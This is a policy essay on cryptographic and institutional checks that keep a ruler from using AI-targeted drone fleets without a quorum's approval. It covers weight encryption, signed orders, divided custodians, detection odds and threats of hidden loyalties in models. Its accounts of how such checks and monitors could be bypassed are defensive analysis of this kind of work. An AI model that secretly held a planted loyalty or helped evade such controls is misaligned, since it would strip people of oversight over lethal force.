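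Splitting the key among several parties does not guarantee that they know what they are approving. To unlock 200 drones, each keyholder's device might perform 200 decryptions, while a judge who holds a key sees only a line of text on a screen. If the device displays an order for a border district but signs one for the capital, the signature is still valid. If one ministry supplied the devices for all five keyholders, the devices could also send it all five key shares. The keyholders would need to choose their own suppliers and have their own experts inspect the devices.

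### Where the weights exist unencrypted

A well-run quorum can keep the key secret, but any computer that runs the model normally needs the weights in readable form. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for a drone that has to recognize a moving target.

Suppose the drone's model has two billion weights of one byte each. The file is then two gigabytes, and someone can copy it to a memory stick in under a minute.

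| Stage | Why readable weights exist there | What could keep anyone from copying them |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The chips change the weights at every step | Sealed chips with encrypted links between them |
| Saved versions and backups | Operators save the model regularly in case of a crash | Encryption before the file leaves the chips |
| Adaptation to the drone | Engineers shrink the model and compare versions | The same work on sealed chips only |
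| Test range | Crews fly the model again and again | The same lock on test drones as on all others |
| Factory | Staff may encrypt the file just before loading it | Encryption at the laboratory |
| Drone in storage | None exist | The quorum's key |
| Drone in use | The processor needs them to recognize targets | Memory inside the sealed enclosure, erased after landing |

The cryptography fully protects the weights only in storage. Everywhere else, the lock depends on hardware or on people who follow the rules.

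The weights are most exposed during training, since a big model may occupy thousands of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips, which would help keep outsiders from reading the weights. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the protected mode of existing AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. A small targeting model might need far fewer chips, which makes sealed training easier to arrange but also makes it cheaper for a ruler to train another model.

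A laboratory that encrypts the finished model and deletes the original can easily forget versions saved during training. A copy from the day before training ended is probably almost as good as the finished model. Erasing the model requires finding all such copies, including those on backup systems designed to preserve files deleted by mistake.

Testing may be the hardest stage to secure. Before a weapon enters service, crews might fly it thousands of times, and engineers will want to look inside the model after each failure. Nobody will ask a judge and two legislators to approve every flight, so some test drones will probably be left permanently unlocked. If the test team works for the ruler, it will have access to the unlocked model.

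When a drone flies, the chip decrypts the weights into its memory. Petrie and colleagues would put all of that memory inside the enclosure, and a separate circuit would erase the secrets if someone tried to open it. A state can take apart as many of its own drones as it likes, so how long this would hold depends on the tamper protection. Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody swaps out a drone's chip during a conflict. Encrypted weights help somewhat because a replacement chip arrives without a model, but they don't help if the ruler has another copy of the model to load onto it.

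The 10,000 drones all use the same model, so a single copy of the weights from any of these stages would let engineers equip new drones, or old ones with new chips, without contacting the keyholders again. If each of the six exposed stages had a 95 percent chance of leaving no copy behind, and the stages were independent, the chance that no copy survived would be about 74 percent. That estimate is too high if the ruler already controls the laboratory while it trains the model, because the ruler can order someone to keep a copy, and the six stages then fail together.

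The lock is therefore more credible against a future ruler than against the present one. If a government trains its model on sealed chips while the keyholders' own inspectors watch, its successor could inherit 10,000 drones but no readable copy of the model. The lock and the inspectors must be in place before the first training run, because the keyholders need evidence that no readable copy ever left the chips. A promise to delete spare copies afterwards gives them very little assurance, since no test can show that a file exists nowhere in the world.

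### Locking the weights or locking each order

A state could instead leave the weights readable and require the quorum's signature on every order. An order might authorize 200 drones to attack military vehicles in one border district until midnight, and carry a serial number so that nobody could use it twice. Each drone would check the signature and those limits before firing.

Signed orders give the keyholders much finer control than unlocking the weights, which only lets them decide whether the drones can work at all. Once unlocked, a model that recognizes vehicles at the border will recognize them just as well in the capital. Signed orders also put the key at less risk, because nothing secret has to enter the drone.

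A check on orders is weaker than encrypting the weights, though, when a ruler controls the firmware. A drone that verifies signatures already has everything it needs to attack, so anyone who deletes the check or replaces the stored public key has a complete weapon. If the weights are encrypted, deleting the unlocking step doesn't help, because the model remains unreadable without the keys.

| | Lock on the weights | Signature on each order |
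|---|---|---|
| What the quorum decides | Whether the drone can find targets | Where, when and against what it may attack |
| If someone deletes the code for it | The model stays unreadable | The drone attacks without approval |
| After approval | The chip has a readable model until it erases it | The order expires, if the drone's clock and software are honest |
| If one drone leaks its secrets | All drones can use the copied model | The signing key stays safe |

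The two methods could be combined, so that the chip would decrypt the weights only after verifying a signed order and would erase them when the order ended. If each drone had its own delivery key, releasing the keys for 200 drones would leave the other 9,800 locked. But the erasure would depend on the chip and its firmware, because cryptography can keep a key from a machine that has never had it but cannot take back a key the machine already has.

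This limit is more serious in war. Keyholders can't meet before every sortie, so they would probably approve weeks or months of operations at once. If they unlocked the whole force for three months, the ruler would command 10,000 working drones for that time, restrained only by the check on orders. Locking the weights mainly protects a peacetime stockpile. This is useful because a ruler who tried to seize power in peacetime would start with drones that can't find targets. But a ruler might start or prolong a war to get them unlocked.

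Offline licensing, described by O'Gara and colleagues, could shorten the exposure by letting a chip run only while it has a valid license. They have data-center chips and regulators in mind, but the quorum could issue week-long licenses for drones. The force would then stop working if the keyholders did nothing, so a ruler would need their continuing consent, not just their initial consent. But as with approval in flight, an enemy who cut off the keyholders for long enough would also disarm the force.

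### How secure the cryptography is in late 2026

Shamir's secret sharing needs no unproven assumption, so no mathematical discovery can weaken it. But the cipher on the weights, the encryption that delivers its key and the signatures on orders and firmware are all safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. In 2026, AI models found better attacks on several schemes that rely on such problems.

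In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also announced a new attack on AES, the likely choice for encrypting the weights. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works only on versions with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither result affected any system in use at the time.

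In November, Anthropic shared results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These American standards, for delivering keys and for signatures respectively, are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm solves some related problems much faster than anyone had expected, but Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the improvement appears only at extremely large sizes, whereas the standardized schemes use structures of size 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of either standard. For now, nobody could use this result to unlock a drone, but the group expects others to improve the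 attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice.

Less is publicly known about a separate set of findings. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. According to the statement, they do not affect the American post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice results and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or revealed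 whether the findings break or only weaken them.

It makes sense for a designer to build the lock on the post-quantum standards. The toy method with powers of A would be a poor choice for a weapon with a long service life, because a large quantum computer could break the full-size version. But the disclosure also puts the keyholders at a disadvantage, because the companies reported the details to the US government and withheld them from the public. If Americans built a lock against their own president today, the president's agencies would know more about the weaknesses of current cryptography than the people who chose the algorithms. The keyholders would need cryptographers with access to the same findings.

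Threshold versions of the new standards are still at an early stage. The standards institute, NIST, lists 60 preliminary designs from its 2026 call. Twenty-four cover signature schemes that NIST has specified, including three for ML-DSA. Only two cover NIST's encryption schemes, although several more propose threshold decryption for other encryption schemes. One entry, Kettle, is a threshold version of HAWK, the scheme that Anthropic's researchers had weakened. NIST planned to set deadlines for full submissions only after the last preview talks in October. A state seeking a quantum-resistant lock now would find more candidates for signing orders than for releasing weights.

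The encryption on the weights also has to stay secure for longer than the signature scheme. If cryptographers find a flaw in a signature scheme, the state can replace it, and forgeries made with the old one become useless. But a ruler can copy the encrypted weights today and decrypt them when a better attack appears, whatever the drones use by then. A ten-year-old model might still be good enough to use against a crowd, even if it is useless against a modern army.

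Designers can prepare for new attacks by making the cryptography replaceable. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems on December 2 to list the public-key algorithms they use and to deal with equipment they cannot patch. Products bought for these systems from January 1, 2027, must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto adds that, under the guidance, being able to replace an algorithm matters at least as much as the algorithm's strength.

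This is good advice for almost any system, but awkward for a lock meant to bind the government. If the designers build the lock into a fixed circuit, no update can remove or repair it. If they make it replaceable, a ruler who controls the updates can remove it. They could require the quorum to sign any change to the lock, so that a ruler would need the same three keyholders to change it as to open it. They could also follow CIRG's advice to combine signature schemes, using two based on different mathematics so that one discovery would not defeat both. The drone would still have to reject any update without the keyholders' signatures, which depends on the chip's root of trust.

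## The case for dividing weights, firmware and chips among independent parties

A drone can reject every update that lacks the keyholders' signatures, but a ruler who owns the chip factory can order chips that accept any update. A ruler who owns the laboratory or the signing key can get around the check in other ways. Supporters of divided control conclude that no authorization check can hold if one party controls every layer of the weapon, however good the cryptography is. They want the layers to have different owners, whom the ruler cannot replace.

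The coup study from Forethought favors buying military AI from several providers. It also recommends "vertical disintegration", in which different companies handle different stages of AI production. Armed forces already use different companies for some layers of their AI systems, for ordinary commercial reasons. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command has used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. That arrangement divides the work between the two companies, but a commander does not need either company's approval for a strike.

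### One custodian for each layer

Suppose the state with 10,000 drones still has its five keyholders approve operations, but gives control of the weights, firmware and chips to separate custodians. A public trust, whose directors the legislature appoints, keeps the only readable copy of the targeting model's weights. An office under the supreme court holds the firmware signing key. A board with members from both main parties decides who may buy the chips and renews the licenses the chips need to keep working.

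The trust loads the model onto the drones in encrypted form, and the drones can decrypt it only after the keyholders approve. The signing office issues firmware that also requires the keyholders' approval before a drone fires. The chip company builds the office's public key into each chip's root of trust, so the chips run only firmware signed by that office.

A ruler who wants to use these drones without the keyholders needs a usable model, firmware that accepts it without requiring approval, and a chip that runs the firmware. If only the trust gives in, the ruler has a readable model, but the firmware still blocks the weapon. If only the signing office gives in, the ruler can delete the approval check, but the model stays encrypted. If both give in and the licensing board does not, the drones stop working when their licenses expire. One firm refusal is enough to stop the ruler, unless the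 ruler can get the missing part elsewhere.

| Layer | What a refusal does | What could replace the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The drones cannot recognize targets | Another model |
| Firmware signing key | The chips reject firmware without the check | New chips that accept the ruler's own key |
| Chips | The ruler gets no new chips, and the old ones stop when their licenses expire | Chips from another factory |

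The strength of the scheme depends less on the number of custodians than on how many layers the ruler cannot replace. If each of the three custodians independently had a 30 percent chance of giving in, the ruler would have about a 3 percent chance of winning over all of them. But a ruler with a supply of new chips that accept any firmware can bypass both the signing office and the licensing board. The ruler then needs only the trust's cooperation, and the chance of success rises to 30 percent. A ruler who also has another good model doesn't need any of the custodians.

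The weights may be the easiest layer to replace. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Chips look more promising. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield proposes that companies should get large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, with governments supervising companies and states supervising one another. Control over chips would restrain a head of state only if someone outside the ruler's command controlled the supply and the drones needed chips that few factories can make.

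### How pressure changes the odds

Custodians and keyholders are people, and a ruler can threaten them. If five keyholders each have an independent 30 percent chance of giving way, the ruler's chance of getting at least three is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

If the ruler has already appointed two loyal keyholders, one of the other three is enough, and the chance is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

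Two appointments therefore quadruple the ruler's chance of success. To get the same result by intimidation alone, the ruler would have to raise the chance that each of the five keyholders gives way from 30 percent to about 59 percent. A legislature that wants to protect the quorum should probably pay more attention to who fills vacancies than to guarding the keyholders from threats.

An emergency or an arrest puts pressure on all the keyholders at once, which changes both figures. Suppose each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of giving in during calm periods and a 50 percent chance during crises, and that each makes up half the time. The average chance is still 30 percent.

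| | Ruler needs 3 of 5 keyholders | Ruler has 2 and needs 1 of the other 3 | Ruler needs all 3 custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30 percent each | 16% | 66% | 3% |
| Average over calm and crisis | 25% | 57% | 6% |
| All give way together or none do | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| During a crisis | 50% | 88% | 13% |

Correlated pressure helps a ruler who needs several people, because many of them are more likely to give way at once. On average it hurts a ruler who needs only one more person, because it is also more likely that everyone stands firm at once. These averages assume that the ruler acts at a random moment. A real ruler can wait for a crisis or start one, and then the bottom row applies, where the ruler's chance is higher than in the independent case in all three columns.

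### Which protections a head of state can remove

Forethought's study proposes countermeasures for democracies, and some of them, including buying from several providers, are meant to guard against disloyal AI companies rather than presidents. The study warns that a company could train its model to be secretly loyal to the company, and recommends enough independent suppliers that no single one could deliver a coup. It adds that the weapon makers must not all rely on the same AI developer, because one hidden loyalty could then spread to every weapon.

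But having several providers can also make things easier for a ruler. The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier to replace Anthropic, and a ruler whose drones can run any company's model would need only one too. The White House sought this kind of freedom to switch in its memorandum of June 2026. It objected to "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt models from several vendors.

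The state could instead buy from three companies and tie each company's model to a different third of the drones. A ruler who won over one company would then get about 3,300 drones instead of 10,000. But Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The remaining drones would stay locked and unable to intervene, so a third of the force might be enough.

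Separation of duties means that different teams control different stages of a model's development. Under the study's proposal, different people would be in charge of each stage even after AI does most of the work, so that no one could plant a hidden loyalty alone. However, a ruler who controls the laboratory can merge the teams or replace their leaders with one order. The separation then only means that more people know what was done and might disclose it. It is harder to undo when the teams have different employers, as the trust, the signing office and the board do.

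A recorded fingerprint is harder to remove. Engineers make one by running the finished weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one weight out of two billion gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The study recommends storing the number in several safe places and checking regularly that the weights still match it. The opposition, the courts and foreign newspapers could all keep copies that no president could recall.

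But a fingerprint reveals a change to the model only if inspectors can examine the drones, and it can't prevent one. The signing office could issue firmware that runs only a model with the recorded fingerprint. A retrained model would then need new firmware signed by the office, so the ruler couldn't deploy one alone as long as the signing key was safe. The office would also have to sign new firmware for every legitimate improvement to the model.

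According to the study, contracts are especially promising because governments and companies can introduce them fairly easily. Under such a contract, each side could veto especially dangerous projects or deployments. A government that cannot change the contract alone can still end it. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and limits exceptions to a year.

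One of those policies forbids almost exactly what the study recommends. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A military can reasonably want to stop a company from switching off its weapons in a battle, but this requirement also rules out a supplier's veto, including the technically enforced terms of service that the study recommends in the hope that no leader could remove them alone. Such terms work best when the company runs the model on its own computers and can stop serving a customer. The company can't cut off a drone that carries its own model unless the drone needs licenses that the company can decline to renew.

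The policy covers commercial entities and adversaries, and a trust appointed by Congress or an office under a court is neither. Dividing the layers among public bodies might therefore be compatible with the wording, though perhaps not with the memorandum's emphasis on an "unbroken chain of command". If Congress created the custodians by statute, the arrangement would be more durable than a contract, since a president cannot repeal a statute alone. A president willing to break the law could still send soldiers to the trust's building. The trust could guard against this by encrypting its copy under a threshold key and keeping the key shares in different cities, so that soldiers who seized the copy could not read it.

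### What a government can demand from a company

A company can refuse a contract far more easily than it can refuse a legal order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense requires it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. In February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms and threatened to use the act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the legality would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned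 to the supply-chain designation instead.

Without a court ruling, how much a president could extract this way is unclear. An order to deliver existing chips to the Pentagon ahead of other customers is close to the act's ordinary use, but an order to train a model without restrictions, or to sign firmware without the approval check, would force people to make something they had never offered for sale. The trust and the signing office in the example sell nothing, so a law about contract priority would probably be hard to apply to them.

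The act once let the president seize property too. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that power expire in 1953 and has renewed the rest of the act at least 53 times since 1950. Congress has missed the renewal deadline twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service gave September 30 as the next expiry date for most of the act's powers, with a bill pending to extend them by five years. Expiry dates favor the custodians because a legislature that distrusts the president can end a power by not renewing it.

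### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In a letter on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on rules that let the department impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect.

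The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which were also present in other public models. The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

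The order affected other companies too. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that an executive order of June 2 had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement and that no statute explicitly authorizes one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes the result as a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published its framework for new models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

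Anthropic's compliance with the export order is strong evidence that a private company is a poor custodian against its own government. The company had gone to court rather than accept a contract term, yet it obeyed the export order the same day. The order also barred some of Anthropic's own staff from the models. A ruler could use such a rule to remove a custodian's foreign engineers just before asking it to do something illegal.

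It is weaker evidence that a ruler could obtain an unlocked weapon this way, because the order took two models out of use. A ruler who did that to the drones' model would have 10,000 drones that cannot find a target. Export controls threaten a divided system mainly as blackmail, because a ruler can offer to lift a ruinous order in exchange for a signature or a set of weights. A public trust with no customers would lose little from such an order, unlike a company with hundreds of millions of users, although the ruler might try to cut the trust's budget.

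The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government, not companies, will decide whether a model or a particular use is too dangerous. If so, the parties independent of the ruler have to be other parts of the government. A foreign party holding the weights, firmware or chips would be subject to another state's orders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) notes that the June order made Anthropic cut off allied governments, a week after the White House insisted that no vendor should be able to do the same to the United States.

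### The costs of division

Custodians who can block a ruler's illegal project can also block a lawful defense. Suppose each of the three custodians has a 5 percent chance of being unreachable, or of wrongly refusing, when the state urgently needs a software fix. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 14 percent. If approval instead required any three of five equally reliable custodians, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent, because the fix could go ahead without two of them. Delay is also dangerous, since an enemy who had learned to hijack the drones could attack before a court appointed a new head of the signing office. An emergency procedure that bypassed the custodians would be faster, but a ruler could abuse it, as with the fallback for jammed links.

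The state can reduce this problem without a bypass by putting three people in charge of each layer and requiring two of them to agree. With the same 5 percent chance for each person, the chance of deadlock falls from 14 percent to about 2 percent. If the ruler has a 30 percent chance of winning over each person, the chance of winning over all three layers also falls, from about 3 percent to 1 percent. But if a crisis gives each person a 50 percent chance of giving in, the ruler's chance is about 13 percent with or without the extra people.

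Division also gives foreign enemies more places to attack. A saboteur can ground the drones by destroying the keys of the worst-protected custodian, whereas a spy who wants to use them must defeat every layer. Forethought concedes that a single centralized AI project could protect its weights better against theft and might ease the race between developers. It still opposes centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because one project with a large lead would be hard for outsiders to check. Having several developers with good models would also give a ruler several laboratories from which to take a model for the drones.

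The custodians might also conspire. If the trust, the signing office and the board can together produce an unlocked force for a ruler, they can produce one for a general or for themselves. A laboratory might not need partners. The firmware checks only that the model has the recorded fingerprint, so a model would pass if the laboratory had hidden a loyalty in it before the fingerprint was recorded. The study describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger of this kind and recommends that independent auditors examine the weights, the training data and ideally the training code. But auditors who can read the weights can also copy them, so every outside inspection makes the model less secure.

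Separate companies may also be less independent than they look. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, and was reportedly also the partner that demonstrated the flaw in Fable. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Just Security, concerns that Amazon's chief executive raised with the White House led to the June letter. Those concerns may have been a responsible warning about a security flaw, but a plan that counted the two companies as independent custodians would have been weaker than it appeared. A legislature can require custodians to disclose their investors, suppliers and government contracts, but not a private promise to the ruler.

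## The case that a removable check is still worth having

A ruler with enough time can probably get past both locked weights and divided custodians. Some supporters of authorization checks accept this but don't think a check has to be permanent. They argue that it succeeds if removing it takes long enough, and attracts enough attention, for other people to stop the ruler.

The delay from removing a check can matter even if nobody notices the removal. An American president who loses an election in early November leaves office on January 20, about eleven weeks later. A president who first thinks of using the drones on election night would run out of time if engineers needed a year to unlock them, but would have about two weeks left if the work took two months.

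### Who would bother to remove it

Forethought's coup study argues that "many actors might be opportunistic" about seizing power. They would do it if they found themselves able to, but would not spend a year preparing. Suppose that five of a country's next 20 rulers would seize power if one order to 10,000 drones were enough, and that only one of the five would first work for a year to remove a check. The check would then prevent four of the five attempts, even though it can be removed.

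Nobody knows what proportion of rulers a removable check would deter, and it depends on how hard the check is to remove. A ruler who would not spend a year removing it might still spend a weekend. A ruler who has already jailed rivals and dismissed judges is also unlikely to be an opportunist whom the check would deter.

The study also argues that an efficient safeguard is harder to remove, because a leader will struggle to justify removing something that causes little trouble. Its removal would also be stronger evidence of a plot. Suppose that 5 percent of rulers are plotting to seize power and that all of them would remove the check. If the quorum often grounds drones in battle, perhaps half of the honest rulers would remove it too, so a ruler who removed it would have only about a 10 percent chance of being a plotter. If the quorum answers within minutes and rarely gets in the way, perhaps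 2 percent of honest rulers would remove it, and that chance would rise to 72 percent. Engineers who want a check to last should therefore work on fast approvals as well as strong cryptography.

Other powerful people may also defend the check. The judge and the two legislators who hold keys would lose power if it disappeared, and the study suggests that a coalition of such people could preserve a safeguard even if a leader could formally remove it alone. Leaders have some reason to agree to the check in advance, since none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power later.

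The defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June would put the Pentagon's human-judgment rule into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it alone. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill from senior Democrats and that the Republican majority accepted it. So legislators of both parties will sometimes defend a limit on military AI, though they were not yet defying a president who had drones and meant to use them.

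### Why people must agree that the ruler has crossed a line

People who would defend a check still have to act together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the defense of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits only when it is in their interest, usually because they expect resistance if they don't. But citizens differ in what they stand to lose, so they struggle to agree on a common limit by themselves.

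Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, describes the citizens who matter most as conditional defenders. They will resist an abuse of power if they expect enough others to join them, but nobody wants to protest alone under martial law. Even if they would all prefer to resist together, they may all stay home because each expects the others to.

Suppose ten senior officers would refuse to serve a ruler who removed the authorization check from the drones, but the refusal works only if at least seven take part. If each has an independent 60 percent chance of hearing about the removal privately, the chance that at least seven hear is about 38 percent. Even then they might do nothing, because an officer who knows can't tell whether six others do. A public alarm solves both problems. If every keyholder's device and every newspaper reports the removal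 on the same morning, all ten officers know, and each knows that the others know.

When a president removes a check on the control of armed drones, opponents can object to a specific act on a specific date. Without a check to remove, there is no obvious day on which the president's control becomes excessive. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing collectively only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment, and that this standard needs qualities such as stability, openness and clarity. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* similarly lists public and sufficiently clear limits on rulers among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution.

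The Senate committee's bill contains both a clear limit and a vague one. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and most people could recognize a breach of that ban. They would find it much harder to agree on when a commander had stopped exercising "appropriate levels of human judgment". A rule that no armed drone may fire without three approvals is closer to the nuclear ban in clarity, if the law specifies which machines it covers. That may be difficult, because *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

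A clear line does not guarantee resistance. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) credit the American constitution's survival partly to focal points, which are shared markers that help citizens respond together when officials overstep. But they note that most national constitutions last less than two decades.

### How long removal takes, and who notices

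Suppose that removing the check takes T months and that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of noticing in each month. The chance that nobody notices before the work is finished is 0.9^T, which is about 28 percent if the work takes twelve months and 81 percent if it takes two.

A warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. Courts need time to hear a case and legislators to cut off funding, so the last column of this table counts only warnings that come at least three months before the drones are ready.

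| Months to remove the check | Nobody notices | Someone notices | Someone notices with three months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8% | 92% | 89% |
| 12 | 28% | 72% | 61% |
| 6 | 53% | 47% | 27% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 0% |

Removing the check faster reduces the chance of a warning early enough to act on more than it reduces the chance of any warning at all. Cutting the work from twelve months to six lowers the chance that anyone notices by about a third, but lowers the chance of a timely warning by more than half. AI agents that rewrite software quickly also reduce the number of people who know about the project, so the chance that someone notices in a given month may fall too. If it fell to 2 percent, a two-month removal would have only a 4 percent chance of being noticed.

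Detection also has to deter the ruler. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which is about enforcing treaties on computing power, uses a standard condition for deterrence, under which a rational actor cheats only if the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. With the figures in the table, a ruler who needs twelve months would cheat only if the gain were more than 2.5 times the penalty. A ruler who needs two months would require a gain of only about a quarter of the penalty. A ruler who controls the courts and the police may face no penalty, in which case no level of detection would be a deterrent.

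A 10 percent monthly chance may be too high if outsiders rely on leaks. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated leak rates from three exposed scandals. One involved unsound forensic tests at the FBI, which had a forensic staff of about 500 and took six years to be exposed. Those numbers imply that each person had at least a 0.0245 percent chance per year of giving the secret away. At that rate, a secret drone project with 200 people would have about a 5 percent chance of leaking within a year, compared with 72 percent in the table. But Grimes counted the entire forensic staff, deliberately making the secret look easier to keep. Counting only the 28 hair analysts at the center of the scandal raises the drone project's chance of leaking within a year to about 44 percent.

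The FBI case also shows that reporting a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the flawed tests between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies as their cases went on. At least 87 percent of them appeared to act for moral reasons, and four of the 30 received death threats. Because the cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, they can't show how many people saw wrongdoing and stayed silent. But they do suggest that drone engineers need a body outside the ruler's control where they can report wrongdoing.

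Random inspections could do better than leaks. If a ruler has secretly unlocked 500 of the 10,000 drones, inspectors who examine two random drones each month have about a 10 percent chance of finding an unlocked one. Examining 45 would raise the chance to 90 percent, which is roughly the target that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives for nuclear inspectors looking for significant diversions of material. Inspecting 45 drones a month is a small burden for a state, but it works only if the inspectors can recognize an unlocked drone, the ruler can't choose which ones they see, and technicians can't unlock all 500 between two visits.

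### Exemptions, emergencies and secret factories

A ruler may never need to remove the check outright. The government could exempt test drones this year, border patrols the next and a training regiment after that. Ingham quotes the political scientist James Fearon on elected rulers who undermine democracy in steps "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". Exempting even 5 percent of the force would unlock 500 drones, which might be enough for a coup.

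Budget cuts can weaken a check just as quietly. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected, but Liang notes that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The case for a removable check fails if the ruler can grant gradual exemptions without anyone else's approval and the law sets no limit on the total. A fixed limit of, say, 50 unlocked drones would help because everyone could recognize the fifty-first as a breach, but someone independent would have to count them.

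In an emergency, the ruler can remove the check openly. The detection model doesn't help here, because everyone notices the removal but people disagree about whether it is justified. Ingham recounts that Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president empower the chancellor to rule by decree during vaguely defined emergencies, which opened a constitutional route to authoritarian rule. Forethought also expects crises to reduce scrutiny, because deploying poorly vetted weapons may seem less bad than losing a war.

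Unlocking the drones can do lasting damage even in a genuine emergency. Ingham argues that when an official does something lawful but disputed, citizens who object and citizens who accept it suspect each other of partisanship, so fewer of them expect others to join in resisting a real abuse later. If a president unlocks the drones in a genuine war and locks them again afterwards, the next president might therefore meet less resistance to unlocking them without a war.

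An automatic end date for an emergency exemption is a weak remedy, since 30 days is plenty of time for a coup. The emergency objection succeeds if the ruler alone can declare the emergency and suspend the check, but it is much weaker if the quorum must approve the suspension.

Secret production is the hardest of these problems to solve with better rules. Forethought observes that building a military force is now slow, visible and dependent on many people, but that advanced AI could eventually design and manufacture weapons without human involvement. There would then be no workers who could refuse to take part or reveal the project.

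Searching for hidden computers would probably not help much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify international AI agreements, concludes that inspectors cannot fully rule out even a hidden facility with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although one that large would be difficult to hide. A ruler might need far fewer chips to train a drone's targeting model.

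The case for a removable check fails if a few loyal people can secretly make several hundred drones. This is difficult now because it takes many workers, but it will become easier as factories automate.

### When a check makes people less careful

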